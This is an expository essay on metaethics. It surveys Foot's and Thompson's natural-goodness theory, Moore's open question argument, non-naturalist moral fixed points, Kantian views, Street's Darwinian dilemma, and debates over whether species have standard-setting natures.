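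In an early paper, Foot tried to show that some words that don't name jobs also supply a standard. She argued that if a people called a man a good "rehtaf" for sacrificing his children to the god Moloch, we could not translate "rehtaf" as "father". Pigden disagrees, pointing out that Roman fathers could lawfully execute their children or sell them into slavery, but we translate the Latin *pater* as "father". He thinks our standard for fathers comes from our moral beliefs about what male parents owe their children, not from the meaning of the word.

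He thinks the same of "a good man". Cecil Rhodes might call an officer a good man for his ruthless devotion to the British Empire, and someone who thought the Empire unjust would disagree. They both know what "man" means, so studying the word won't help them settle the disagreement.

Pigden accepts that we can learn what a good pancreas is by finding out what the pancreas does for the body. But human beings are not organs of a larger animal. If God had made us for a purpose, that purpose might supply a standard, but Pigden doesn't believe in God.

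He is right that the word "man" doesn't contain the standard. But the word "oak" doesn't contain one either, and nobody thinks oaks have jobs or are organs of a larger organism, yet we can still tell healthy oaks from sick ones. So perhaps some way of describing a kind of living thing provides a standard for its members.

### Natural-historical judgements

Michael Thompson, an American philosopher, described such a way in "The Representation of Life" (1995), which became part of his book *Life and Action* (2008). He was interested in the kind of sentence found in field guides and nature films, such as "In spring, the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs." This sentence isn't about any particular bobcat, and it is as true in November as in April.

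Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgements. Their basic form is "The S is F" or "S's do F", where S is a life-form, the kind of living thing an organism is, and F is part of that life-form's way of life.

Statements about how a species lives are not universal laws, because exceptions don't refute them. A bobcat that dies before her first spring has no cubs, but the statement in a field guide that bobcats have cubs in spring is still true. These statements aren't statistics either. Mayflies breed shortly before they die, even though most mayflies die too young to breed. Conversely, if most of the wolves alive today caught mange, it would not follow that mange is part of how wolves live.

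The difference also shows in how these judgements combine. Suppose 60 per cent of the wolves in a forest have sound teeth and 60 per cent have sound hearing. Most have sound teeth and most have sound hearing, but perhaps only 20 per cent have both. We can, however, infer from "Wolves have 42 teeth" and "Wolves hunt in packs" that wolves have 42 teeth and hunt in packs. If we keep adding to the description, it may eventually fit no actual wolf completely.

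Explaining natural-historical judgements as laws with an unstated condition, such as "unless something interferes", is circular, because we rely on those judgements to decide what counts as interference. An acorn sprouts in damp soil but not in a desk drawer. We say that the drawer interferes and the soil doesn't because we already know how oaks live.

Geach had noticed something similar in 1956. He remarked that most chess moves are legal, and that this is more than a generalisation about what players happen to do. If we tried to describe a world in which most chess moves were illegal, we would soon be talking nonsense.

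Thompson also argued that we need to know an organism's life-form to know what is going on in it. For example, cell division is reproduction in an amoeba but not in a person's skin.

He then gives a simple rule for judging defects. If the S is F, and this S is not F, then this S is defective in that respect. For example, bobcats have four sound legs, so a bobcat with a lame leg has a defect. This judgement doesn't depend on anyone wanting bobcats to run, or on the bobcat being a tool or an organ. Pigden said the word "man" doesn't supply this sort of standard.

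### Foot on roots, wolves and the will

In *Natural Goodness*, Foot adopts Thompson's account but restricts the rule to features that play a part in how members of the species develop, survive or reproduce. If the blue patch on a blue tit's head does nothing for the bird, as she assumes, a blue tit without one is unusual but not defective. An oak needs strong, deep roots because it is tall and heavy and stays in one place, so shallow roots are a defect in an oak. A plant with a different way of life may do well with shallow roots.

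A defect need not harm the individual that has it. Wolves hunt in packs, and Foot imagines a wolf that eats its share of the kill but never joins the hunt. It may be the best-fed wolf in the pack, but she says it is still defective, as is a bee that finds nectar but doesn't show the other bees where it is.

Foot agrees with Geach that we can judge a wolf's way of hunting without first judging that the world is better with wolves in it.

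Human good is more varied than that of plants and animals. People can survive and have children without being able to follow a story or laugh at a joke, but Foot thinks they would be missing something human beings need. She also says that a person who chooses not to have children doesn't necessarily choose badly, since other things in their life may make it a good choice.

Foot thinks moral judgements are judgements about the will. We call someone a bad person because of what he chooses and what he counts as a reason for choosing it, not because he has poor eyesight or a poor memory.

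Foot relies here on an argument about promises by Elizabeth Anscombe, who was Geach's wife and Foot's colleague at Oxford. Human beings often need others to do things for them in the future, and they can't always use force or rely on affection. Promises let them depend on people who might otherwise have no reason to help. So human good requires that people treat their promises as binding.

Foot illustrates this with a story about the Russian anthropologist Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay. A servant had agreed to work for him on condition that Maclay never photograph him, because he believed a photograph would take something away from him. One day Maclay found the servant asleep and badly wanted a picture. The servant would never have known, and it is hard to see how the picture would have hurt him, but Maclay kept his promise. Foot thinks he was right, because people can't rely on promises if those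 who make them feel free to break them whenever it seems harmless.

### From human life to one embezzler

We can now return to the embezzler and ask why his nature should require honesty of him and not merely cunning. He is healthy, popular and rich, and nobody suspects him. Foot and Thompson would not try to show that his thefts are making him miserable. They could reason like this:

1. Human beings get much of what they need by leaving money, tools and children with people they can't watch.
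2. They can do this because human beings treat another person's trust as a reason not to take advantage of it.
3. This man's employer trusted him with the firm's money, and he took it.
4. So his will is defective in that respect.

The first two steps are natural-historical judgements, so they can be true however many embezzlers there are, just as a judgement about the mayfly's life cycle can be true however many mayflies die young. This man's doing well doesn't refute the argument either, since the lazy wolf is also doing well and is still defective as a wolf.

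But someone might offer a different natural history, in which human beings are trustworthy when others are watching and take what they want when they can get away with it. Any newspaper contains plenty of evidence for this.

Foot could answer that cheating depends on trust, and not the other way round. If everyone stole from the till, nobody would be left in charge of one, and there would be nothing to embezzle. This difference is real, but it may not be enough to show that cheating is a defect. In some species of fish, a few males fertilise eggs in nests that others have built, and biologists describe both ways of breeding as normal for the species.

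The second step is therefore the difficult one. We see people being both honest and dishonest, but we need some way to tell which belongs to the human way of life and which is a failure in it. If we can tell only because we already know that honesty is good, we haven't learned that from natural history.

### Knowing the human form from within

In "Apprehending Human Form" (2004), Thompson addressed the related worry that, if moral standards depend on the human life-form, we would have to study human beings as a zoologist studies bobcats before we could know that cruelty is wrong. He replied that at least some of our knowledge of our own life-form does not come from this kind of study.

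A woman working on a crossword knows that she is thinking without having to observe herself frowning or chewing her pencil. Thompson argues that thinking, like seeing or growing, is something an individual does as a bearer of a life-form. So in knowing that she is thinking, she has some grasp of her own life-form, even if she has never read any biology.

He suggests that moral knowledge can be like this. A man with a good upbringing sees that he has a reason to return a borrowed ladder because he promised to. He doesn't infer this from a study of how human beings live. But he is living a human life when he recognises such reasons and acts on them, and he may thereby know something about what human life is like. This knowledge is general, since he would expect other people to recognise the same reasons.

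This puts Thompson between the two groups of Thomists. He agrees with Grisez and Finnis that we don't first study human nature and then work out what is good for us. But he agrees with their opponents that moral knowledge is knowledge of human nature, because what we know from within is a truth about our life-form.

If Thompson is right, we have another way to decide between the two descriptions of human honesty. People who keep faith with others can draw on their own understanding of why they do it, as well as on what they read in newspapers. But the embezzler is also living a human life from within, and taking whatever nobody will miss may seem natural to him. Thompson can reply that the embezzler's grasp of the human form is defective, as is his will. But this assumes that honesty belongs to the human form, which the embezzler would deny.

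A creature that didn't share our life-form would lack this inner knowledge. It would have to learn about human beings as we learn about bobcats, by watching them and comparing one with another, though it could also read our books and ask us questions. Thompson's argument doesn't show that it couldn't learn that human beings need to be able to trust one another. We know a great deal about what wolves need without having been wolves. But the creature would be learning about a life it was not itself living. Unlike the man with the ladder, it would not be exercising the capacity to which its judgement refers when it judged that a promise binds a human being.

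### Attributive and analogical

Geach's view that "good" depends on a noun resembles Aquinas's view that "good" is analogical, since on both views we have to know what we are calling good. But an attributive adjective can have the same meaning with every noun. "Big" means roughly "larger than most things of its kind" for both fleas and elephants. "Square of" likewise means the same for two and for three. "Good" could be both attributive and univocal if, for example, it always meant "meeting the standard for things of its kind". It would then pass Scotus's test too, because it would be a contradiction to both affirm and deny that a knife meets the standard for knives.

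A word can also be analogical without being attributive. "Healthy" has different but connected senses when we apply it to a dog and to a diet. But a healthy dog that is also a pet is a healthy pet, so "healthy" isn't attributive in the way "big" is.

To get from Geach's conclusion to Aquinas's, a Thomist therefore needs to show that an oak meets its standard in a different sense than a person meets hers. Peters also treats analogy separately. He first finds a noun for "good" to modify in "God is good", and only later adds that Aquinas would say the word applies to God analogically.

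Foot takes the opposite view from Aquinas, at least for living things. She says in *Natural Goodness* that "good" does not change its meaning between the roots of plants and the wills of human beings. In both cases we compare an individual with the way of life of its kind. If Foot is right, someone who has learned from oaks what a natural defect is can understand what is wrong with an embezzler without learning a new sense of "defect", but they do have to learn how human beings live.

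## Moral truths that do not depend on one's nature: non-naturalists and Kantians

If a customer breaks a clerk's fingers because he kept her waiting for ten minutes, anyone who hears about it can tell that she acted wrongly, apparently without any view about human nature. It doesn't seem to matter what kind of creature she is, either. If the customer were a visitor from another planet, few people would want to study its way of life before condemning what it did.

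Non-naturalists, who deny that moral facts are natural facts, and Kantians, who think moral requirements bind anyone who can reason, both build on judgements like these. Both deny that moral principles depend on human nature, though they can agree that applying the principles requires knowledge of human beings. Someone who didn't know that broken fingers hurt, for example, could not understand what the customer did to the clerk.

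### Moore's open question argument

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore based his case for a simple, non-natural goodness on open questions, which we can't answer just by understanding the words. "Are all bachelors unmarried?" is closed, but "Are all bachelors under forty?" is open. Moore thought that "Is it good?" stays open however fully we describe a thing in natural terms. We can know, for instance, that something is what we desire to desire and still ask whether it is good. Pigden, in *Identifying Goodness*, reconstructs the argument roughly like this:

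1. For any natural description X, "Are X things good?" is an open question.
2. If two expressions mean the same, every competent speaker can see this on reflection.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any natural description.
4. Words with different meanings stand for different properties.
5. So goodness is not identical with any natural property.

Geach rejected the first step because he thought the question makes no sense until we supply a noun. The second and fourth steps face other objections.

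The second leads to the paradox of analysis. People can use the word "lie" all their lives without being able to say whether a lie has to be false, so a correct definition can teach them something. But if every competent speaker could see at once that a correct definition was correct, no correct definition could be informative. Casimir Lewy raised this objection in 1964.

Bob Durrant argued against the fourth step in 1970. Physicists discovered that heat in a gas is the motion of its molecules, even though the word "heat" doesn't mean "the motion of molecules". Goodness could likewise be a natural property even if nobody could learn this from the meaning of "good". Naturalists such as Richard Boyd took up this idea.

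Pigden accepts both objections and offers a more cautious argument. If some competent speakers can conceive of something that is X but not good, that is evidence, though not proof, that "X" and "good" differ in meaning. Every natural definition proposed so far has failed this test, so "good" probably has no natural definition.

He then argues that without such a definition we could not discover by experiment which natural property goodness is. Physicists could find out what heat is because they already understood it as whatever melts ice, makes things feel hot and raises the mercury in a thermometer, so they knew which effects to trace to a cause. We don't know what to look for in the case of goodness unless "good" also means "whatever has such and such effects". But then we would already have a natural definition of it, and Moore would have been wrong from the start.

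Pigden admits that this doesn't prove that goodness isn't a natural property. Someone might also come to believe that goodness is pleasure by thinking about which lives are worth living. But she would then be relying on moral knowledge that didn't come from experiments.

### Does the argument touch Aquinas?

Aquinas says that the good is what is desirable, or what perfects a thing as its end. "Is what perfects a thing good for it?" doesn't look like an open question. But Aquinas calls a thing perfect if it lacks nothing it ought to have, and by "desirable" he means worth wanting, not just desired. Because these descriptions are already normative, they aren't natural descriptions in Moore's sense, and the first step of his argument doesn't apply to them.

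Porter (2025), in *Normativity and the Good*, denies that Aquinas was trying to define "good." "Good is to be done and pursued" would be a definition only if we understood pursuing better than we understand good. But we can see that a man walking up and down a beach is pursuing something, and not just wandering, only if we see his walking as directed at something he takes to be good. We learn the two ideas together, from our own experience of pursuing things. On this reading, Aquinas agrees with Moore that we can't explain "good" in simpler terms but, unlike Moore, doesn't think it names one simple property.

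Moore's question is harder for Thomists to answer when they say that living according to human nature is morally good. Pigden says that even if nature sets a standard for human beings, we can still ask whether a person who meets it is morally good. He mentions vampires in television dramas who give up killing people, partly out of conscience. They abandon the way of life natural to vampires, and viewers think better of them for it.

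A Thomist could answer that these vampires can reason, so it is natural for them to follow reason rather than appetite. She could add that an open question may have only one right answer. Aquinas thought some self-evident truths are evident only to people who understand their subject well. These replies are fair, but they show only that moral goodness and living according to one's nature might coincide, and the Thomist still has to argue that they do.

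Moore's argument may be more about "ought" than about "good". *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics* (2025) credits the American philosopher William Frankena with seeing that the idea of normativity, of what we ought to do or have reason to do, drove the argument. If Frankena was right, Thomists can answer Moore's question about "good" and still face one about "ought". An oak with deep roots is a good oak, even if nobody can say why oaks ought to be good oaks. But a person who learns that honesty would complete her can still ask why she ought to be honest.

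### Moral fixed points

Non-naturalism was unpopular for decades after Moore's death in 1958, but several philosophers have since revived it. Russ Shafer-Landau defended it in *Moral Realism* (2003), and Derek Parfit and David Enoch each published a long defence in 2011. Parfit and Enoch disagree about what moral truths add to the world. Parfit thought they resemble mathematical truths. Seven is prime, but this doesn't require numbers to exist somewhere as planets do. Enoch thinks there are further facts that make moral claims true. He argues that we can't seriously deliberate about what to do without assuming such facts, and that this entitles us to believe in them, much as physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because they need them to explain their observations.

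Non-naturalists generally think we know basic moral truths by reflection, much as a mathematician can find out whether there is a largest prime number by thinking about primes, without observing anything. Shafer-Landau, for example, holds that some moral principles are self-evident, meaning that anyone who properly understands them has good enough reason to believe them.

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2014) develop this idea in *The moral fixed points*, where they list principles that they think any moral system for people like us must include. For example, they hold that it is wrong to humiliate others simply for pleasure, and wrong to break a promise that someone is relying on simply because keeping it is inconvenient. They also hold that there is some reason to help people in distress when helping is easy and requires very little sacrifice.

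They regard these principles as conceptual truths. They argue that humiliating people for fun falls under the concept of wrongness because of what that concept is. Someone who understands the concepts can therefore know the principle, just as someone who understands "actual" and "possible" can know that whatever is actual is possible. Neither truth has to cause the person's belief in it. The principles are not definitions, since "wrong" doesn't mean "humiliating someone for fun", so they are compatible with a cautious argument like Pigden's, though not with Moore's claim that all such questions are open.

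If this is right, sceptics who deny that anything is wrong have failed to grasp or apply a concept. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau say that a brilliant philosopher can make this mistake after following a subtle but unsound argument. Evers and Streumer (2016), in *Are the Moral Fixed Points Conceptual Truths?*, deny that such sceptics are conceptually deficient. Ingram, in *The Moral Fixed Points*, is sympathetic to non-naturalism but also doubts the strategy.

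An atheist can agree that the concept of God includes perfection and still deny that God exists. Similarly, a moral sceptic can agree that if anything were wrong, humiliating people for fun would be, and still deny that anything is wrong. Concepts alone don't seem to settle whether either is right. In *How to Define 'Moral Realism'*, Swinburne (2024) uses fixed points more modestly, to mark out which systems of principles count as moral. He thinks we reach such a system by reflective equilibrium, adjusting our principles and our judgements about cases until they fit together.

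The fixed points also depend more on human nature than they first appear to. Cuneo and Shafer-Landau restrict them to "beings like us", who are mortal, have bodies, feel pain, and are capable of friendship and self-esteem. They add that killing might not be wrong in the way it is now if people came back to life shortly after being killed. Thomists would count most of the features they list as part of human nature.

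Cuneo and Shafer-Landau consider the objection that the concept of wrongness can't contain so much information about human beings. They answer that one concept can lead to another. Wrongness applies only to what rational agents do, rational agents can form intentions, ordinary human beings can form intentions, and ordinary human beings are mortal and feel pain. But the step to human beings is weak, because the idea of forming intentions doesn't imply that anyone who forms them will die or can be hurt.

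A non-naturalist can avoid the problem by making the principles more general. For example, it may be wrong to make a creature suffer for fun, whatever its nature, and facts about natures may show only which creatures suffer and what makes them suffer.

### A law for rational beings as such

Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that moral laws must hold for every rational being, so we can't base them on the special features of human beings. To test a principle, he asked whether a person acting on it could also will that everyone act on it. One of his examples is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. The man is relying on other people not to do the same, because if everyone in need made such promises, nobody would believe them and he couldn't get money by making one.

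This resembles Foot's argument about promises, but Foot begins with what human beings need, while Kant begins with a conflict in what the man wills. To see the conflict, the man needs to know roughly how lenders behave, but not whether honesty would complete him.

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard combines Kant's view with ideas from Plato and Aristotle. As Porter explains, Korsgaard starts from the experience of having to do what we don't want to do. People go out to vote in the rain and telephone relatives they would rather avoid, though nobody makes them. Korsgaard explains this experience through her account of action. A person has many impulses, and to act, rather than be carried along by the strongest, she has to bring them together as a single agent. She does this by following principles of practical reason. Taking the means to her ends makes her effective, and acting on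 principles she could will as laws makes her the author of her own movements.

Korsgaard compares this to building a house. The purpose of a house lets us recognise a pile of bricks and timber as a house, and judge that a house with a leaking roof is a bad one. Similarly, a person who ignores the principles of practical reason acts badly by the standard of action itself. She can't escape this standard by saying she isn't interested in it, because she is trying to act.

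Korsgaard also holds that rational consistency requires us to respect other people's rational agency. This is the hardest part of her theory to defend. The embezzler seems to be a thoroughly unified agent. He plans months ahead and never spends enough to attract attention. Kantians can say that he values his own capacity to choose and that consistency requires him to value the same capacity in his employer. He might reply that he values it because it is his, and that his employer may value their own for the same reason. If he can say this without contradicting himself, being a unified agent doesn't require honesty.

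### How Aquinas compares with Korsgaard and Scanlon

In *Being Realistic about Reasons* (2014), T. M. Scanlon, another American philosopher, takes truths about reasons to be fundamental, so he thinks Korsgaard is trying to explain something that has no deeper explanation. If a woman's child has died, that is a reason for her to feel sad, and Scanlon thinks we can't reduce this to facts about her desires or about what rational agents are like. We can still examine such claims, for example by checking whether they are consistent and what follows from them. He also objects to Korsgaard that an identity gives a person reasons only if she has good reason to adopt or keep it.

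Porter thinks Aquinas resembles both philosophers in part. Like Scanlon, Aquinas does not try to derive the starting point of practical reasoning from facts of another sort. On her reading, truths about God or human nature can't show that we ought to pursue the good, because they matter to our choices only if they point to something worth pursuing. But Aquinas states one general principle, whereas Scanlon starts from particular reasons such as the mother's.

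Aquinas and Korsgaard both think that what a thing is sets the standard for it. Korsgaard says a living thing has a form that it works to maintain, which is close to what Aquinas says about oaks and wolves. But she suggests at one point that ends may belong to how human beings think about the world rather than to the world itself, while Aquinas has no doubt that they belong to the world. He also thinks that a person can knowingly and coherently devote himself to a bad end, which fits the embezzler better than the view that wrongdoing undermines an agent's unity.

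Porter proposes that Scanlon describes the logic of practical reasoning, which has to start from some claim about what is worth doing, while Korsgaard describes the creatures that reason this way and the ends they have. Aquinas needs both descriptions, because he thinks that people can use the first principle without knowing any metaphysics, and that metaphysics explains why creatures like us have such a principle.

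This is a helpful account of Aquinas, but it doesn't give Scanlon a reason to become a Thomist. He could ask Aquinas, as he asks Korsgaard, why I have a reason to seek knowledge even if it completes me. If Aquinas answers that what completes me is worth having, Scanlon can reply that this is a truth about reasons, and that we didn't learn it by studying human nature. Porter is unsure whether Scanlon objects only to deriving reasons from other kinds of fact, or also to any general justification of reasons. If he objects to both, he and Aquinas have less in common than she hopes.

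### Street's Darwinian dilemma

When a forester sees that an oak is sick, its thin crown helps cause her belief. If the crown were full, she would believe something else. Many non-naturalists think moral truths don't cause anything, so they need to explain how our moral beliefs could match these truths except by luck. Philosophers call this the access problem.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, makes the problem more acute for realists, who think that some truths about value are independent of all our evaluative attitudes. She argues that natural selection has deeply influenced what we value. Creatures that took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would have left few descendants. Almost everywhere, people think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and repay those who help them.

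Street argues that selection directly shaped simple tendencies, such as an impulse to help those who have helped us, rather than moral beliefs. Chimpanzees seem to share this impulse. People later thought about these tendencies, endorsed some and resisted others. But if we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that killing another man's children was called for, and our considered moral views would probably be different too. Street says her evolutionary claims are partly speculative, but that her argument depends only on their outline.

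The realist then has to explain how these pressures relate to moral truth. If they are unrelated, Street argues, relying on our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine our course. We would arrive only by an extraordinary coincidence. Careful reflection doesn't solve the problem, because we can test our values only against other values, which selection has also influenced.

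The realist could say instead that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths. Parfit suggested that human beings may have been selected for responding to reasons, as cheetahs were for speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. A parent who feels that she ought to help her crying baby will tend to have more children who survive, whether or not it is independently true that she ought to. The feeling connects a situation with a useful response, as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't involve moral truths, and it shows more clearly why people make these particular judgements.

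The dilemma challenges our reasons for holding our moral beliefs, but it doesn't show that those beliefs are false. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain this type of argument with a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learn that you took the pill, you no longer have a good reason to believe this, though it may still be true.

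### How non-naturalists reply

Enoch offers an explanation that doesn't require moral truths to cause anything. He assumes that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection tends to make creatures value what helps them survive, so it tends to make them value something good. Our values and the truth then match because both are connected with survival.

Critics can object that Enoch assumes survival is good, which is one of the beliefs in question. His defenders can reply that we can't test any of our abilities without relying on some of them, just as opticians use their eyes to study eyes. But an optician can discover that her eyesight is poor, and it is hard to see how Enoch's method could reveal that we had been wrong about survival. In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) instead supposes first that a certain claim about value is true and then that it is false. He concludes that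 in each case realists can accept one side of the dilemma. He thinks evolution adds nothing to the doubts realists already had to answer.

*Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes another common response. If selection undermines realism about reasons for action, it should also undermine realism about reasons for belief. But it seems absurd that what counts as evidence, including the evidence for evolution, depends on our attitudes. A defender of Street could reply that the cases differ because creatures that misjudged where leopards were would not have survived long. The defender would then have to explain why having true beliefs about leopards does not require independent truths about what we have reason to believe.

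Cuneo and Shafer-Landau challenge the assumption that our concepts allow almost anything to have been morally right. If every moral system for people like us must include the fixed points, then evolution did not have to lead us to the correct system out of a vast range of possibilities. They also doubt that selection specifically shaped our ability to recognise conceptual truths. They regard that ability, like the ability to do set theory, as an extension of a general power of reasoning.

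This reply depends on the claim that the fixed points are conceptual truths, and it directly protects only a few moral beliefs. The fixed points don't settle how much we may spend on our own children while strangers go hungry, and natural selection has probably influenced our beliefs about that question.

Other realists dispute the science. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the view that moral attitudes track moral facts against three common objections. Thomas Nagel concedes that non-naturalism conflicts with evolutionary biology as usually understood. According to Cuneo, in *Dissolving the Debunker's Puzzle*, Nagel concludes that the usual account of where moral judgement comes from is mistaken. Nagel is at least consistent, but biologists have a great deal of evidence on their side.

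Kantians have a simpler answer if Korsgaard is right that moral requirements are part of what it is to act. We would then not have to detect truths that exist apart from us. Natural selection might explain why there are agents at all, but any agent could work out the requirements by thinking about what she was doing. But this answer depends on showing that the embezzler's way of acting conflicts with itself.

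### Are natures easier to know?

Thomists seem better placed than non-naturalists to solve the access problem, at least if things have natures that set standards for them. We can learn that loneliness stunts children by observing them. Selection would also have favoured people who judged such things correctly. A parent who could tell a sick child from a healthy one could give care where it was needed, so the truth about the child's health helps explain why the ability was useful. Street's simpler explanation of moral judgements doesn't compete with this one.

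A Thomist can also explain why people tend to value what is good for them. The same evolutionary history that made people need friends made them want friends. If we had evolved differently, both our needs and our wants would have differed, so it is no coincidence that they often agree.

But selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, which isn't what Thomists mean by a completed human life. Aquinas thought that a life without marriage or children could be excellent. Selection may also have made us quick to distrust strangers and slow to forgive. A Thomist has to do more than report our evolved tendencies to say that friendship completes us and holding grudges doesn't. If she relies on her sense of which tendencies are worth having, Street can ask where that sense came from.

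The belief that fulfilling one's nature is what matters raises the same difficulty. By watching children, we can learn that loneliness stunts them, but not that we ought to care whether they are stunted. Street argues that her dilemma also applies to naturalists who are realists in her sense, because people use their values to pick out which natural facts matter, and natural selection has shaped those values.

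Thomists could say that selection can't have distorted their starting point, that good is to be pursued, because nobody can reason about what to do while doubting it. But even Grisez's burglar relies on that principle. It is safe from Street's argument because it has so little content, and we can't infer from it that a person ought to live according to her nature.

*Why Ought We Be Good?* (2023) draws on the German philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand to make a related criticism. It argues that Aquinas's theory, on any plausible reading, lacks categorical norms, which bind people whatever their existing aims and which we can't explain in non-normative terms. Someone sympathetic to Aquinas could add such a norm, perhaps that one ought to respect what is good for any person. But she would then have to explain how we know it, just as non-naturalists have to explain how we know their principles.

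Studying how people live would still help her apply the norm, since she could learn what is good for them. A non-naturalist could learn the same things in the same way, because nothing in her theory prevents her from studying human beings. The customer who broke the clerk's fingers probably knew that it would hurt him. But neither theory has yet explained how we know that his pain was a reason for her to stop, except by relying on some moral belief that Street would question.

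## Whether there are natures that can set a standard

We can learn from observation that loneliness stunts children only if there is something children ought to grow into. Otherwise we can observe that lonely children turn out differently, but not that they turn out worse. Thomists think human nature supplies this standard, while Foot and Thompson think the human life-form does. Many philosophers of biology doubt that any species has a nature that could set such a standard.

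### Species that vary and change

Every atom of gold has 79 protons, and no other atom does. Traditional essentialists thought that species were like elements, so that all human beings, and nothing else, had certain traits that made them human. In "On Human Nature" (1986), the American philosopher David Hull argued that biologists hardly ever find such traits. Most people can speak, for example, but newborn babies can't, and some people never learn to.

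Hull added that even if all human beings and no other animals had some trait, this would be temporary. Species evolve because their members differ, so a trait that everyone has today may once have been rare and may become rare again. On his view, a species is more like a family than like gold, because its members belong to it through their ancestry. Someone who lacks a trait common in their family isn't a defective member of it.

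Part of this argument doesn't apply to natural-historical judgements, because exceptions don't refute them. But when members of a species behave differently, Thompson still has to explain what makes one behaviour part of the life-form and another a departure from it. *Are life forms real?* (Lockhart and Lott 2024) discusses a version of this objection by the philosopher Tim Lewens. Thompson can't appeal to what most members do, since these judgements aren't statistical, or to evolutionary history, since he says they aren't about the past.

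Species also change over time. Woodcock (2018), in *Aristotelian Naturalism vs. Mutants, Aliens, and the Great Red Dragon*, gives the example of meerkats, which call out when they see a predator. The first meerkats to do this behaved unlike other meerkats of their time. If that made them defective, then the first animal to have almost any trait we now consider good in its species was defective too.

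Someone could accept this result and say that each description of a life-form applies only to one stage in a species' evolution. Woodcock thinks defenders of Foot have a better reply, which is to revise the description when a helpful mutation appears. An emu with unusually small wings seems defective if we think of emus as flying birds, but if we think of them as flightless, it is merely using less food to grow wings. But then the standard depends partly on how we decide to describe the bird. Thomists can't accept this, because they think the standard is in the bird before we describe it.

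Runge (2024) argues in *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism as a Metaethical Route to Virtue-Ethical Longtermism* that no description of a life-form is valid if a species that lived by it would die out. If each pair of mute swans laid only one egg in their lives, for instance, the population would halve in every generation. This limits what we can decide about a life-form, but it doesn't tell us whether honesty belongs to human life, because people who steal when nobody is looking have long had children too.

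### What natural selection favoured

Millum (2006), in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*, offers Foot a more precise standard but argues that it undermines her theory. He uses the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function. Roughly, a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of the trait did that explains why the trait exists now. Sparrows have mottled brown feathers because predators missed more of the ancestors that had them, so the function of the feathers is camouflage. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function, because sperm exist today only because a few succeeded.

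This account explains why living things have functions at all, and biologists can sometimes test what it implies about a particular trait. It also distinguishes what a trait is for from what it merely happens to do. Hearts pump blood and make a noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals have hearts.

Natural selection poses a difficulty for Foot because it doesn't aim at an animal's welfare. William FitzPatrick argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Biology and Appeals to Natural Teleology in Ethics* that selection favours whatever spreads the genes behind a trait, which often helps the animal but often does not. A bull elephant seal's aggression can leave him badly injured and crush pups in his way, but it also helps him father more pups. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner. On Millikan's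 account, both kinds of behaviour could have a function.

Foot's own example of Maclay, who kept his promise not to photograph his servant even while the servant was asleep, shows how this standard can conflict with morality. Suppose that people keep promises because natural selection favoured doing so. People who never kept promises would have found nobody willing to cooperate with them. But people who always kept promises would have missed what they could have gained by occasionally breaking one in secret. Millum compares this with speed in deer. A deer with longer legs and less fat would run faster, but it would also take longer to grow and have less energy in reserve, so selection favours a moderate speed. He thinks it would favour moderate honesty for similar reasons. We can apply his reasoning to Maclay like this:

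1. Promise-keeping has the function of securing the benefits of cooperation without unnecessary cost.
2. Maclay could have taken the photograph without the servant finding out and refusing to work for him.
3. So a well-functioning human being in Maclay's place would have taken it.
4. But Maclay ought not to have taken it.
5. So functioning well, in this sense, is different from acting well.

If Foot accepted this account of function and kept her theory, she would have to reject the fourth step. Millum points out that she might also have to criticise people for being kind to strangers or for failing to exploit the vulnerable. He thinks this is absurd and concludes that we mean different things by "good" when we praise roots and when we praise people.

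Millum admits that his history of promising is very simple. People often misjudge whether anyone will find out that they broke a promise, so a habit of keeping every promise might have done better than a habit of calculating whether to keep each one. Much of our honesty may also come from upbringing. But a better history would not solve Foot's problem. Even if natural selection had favoured perfect honesty, honesty would be good by this standard only because it helped people leave more descendants.

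### How organisms live and how they came to live that way

William Harvey showed in 1628 that the heart pumps blood around the body. He knew nothing about natural selection, and he would have been right about the heart whether God had created it or it had evolved. Lockhart and Lott use this example to distinguish what a part does in an organism's life from how organisms came to have that part. Natural-historical judgements concern what the part does. Lott had already argued in *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012) that an evolutionary account neither discredits nor replaces these judgements.

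Foot also had a moral reason for setting standard evolutionary biology aside. According to Bloomfield, in *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology*, she did so partly because people can flourish without having children.

But Harvey's example doesn't refute Millikan's account of function, because her followers can say that Harvey knew the heart's function without knowing what made it its function. Lockhart and Lott accept that the account aims to explain present functions and doesn't merely change the subject.

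They also deny that Thompson was describing an everyday way of talking about animals that scientists have left behind. Their main example is a 2023 article in *Cell* about a network of proteins under the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. The researchers explain what each part of the network does, not just what they found in most of their samples. If a disease deformed the network in 99 per cent of pigs, the researchers would have no reason to withdraw the article. Similarly, biologists write in the same passage that all monarch butterflies go through five larval stages and that over 90 per cent die as eggs or larvae.

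In *Neo-Aristotelian naturalism as ethical naturalism*, Moosavi describes a bolder claim that Lott and John Hacker-Wright have defended. They extend Thompson's point about cell division to science as a whole, arguing that biologists can't even identify an organism they study without some idea of its life-form.

This is a good argument that we need the concept of a life-form, but it may not show that there are life-forms. Sailors who navigate by the stars treat them as points on a huge sphere around the earth, which works very well even though there is no such sphere. Lewens suggests that life-forms could similarly be devices we use to organise our observations. Lockhart and Lott reply that nobody has given a good reason to doubt that life-forms exist, and that biologists correct their descriptions of them by looking at organisms. A sceptic could answer that sailors also correct their star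 charts by looking at the sky, and that this doesn't show the sphere exists.

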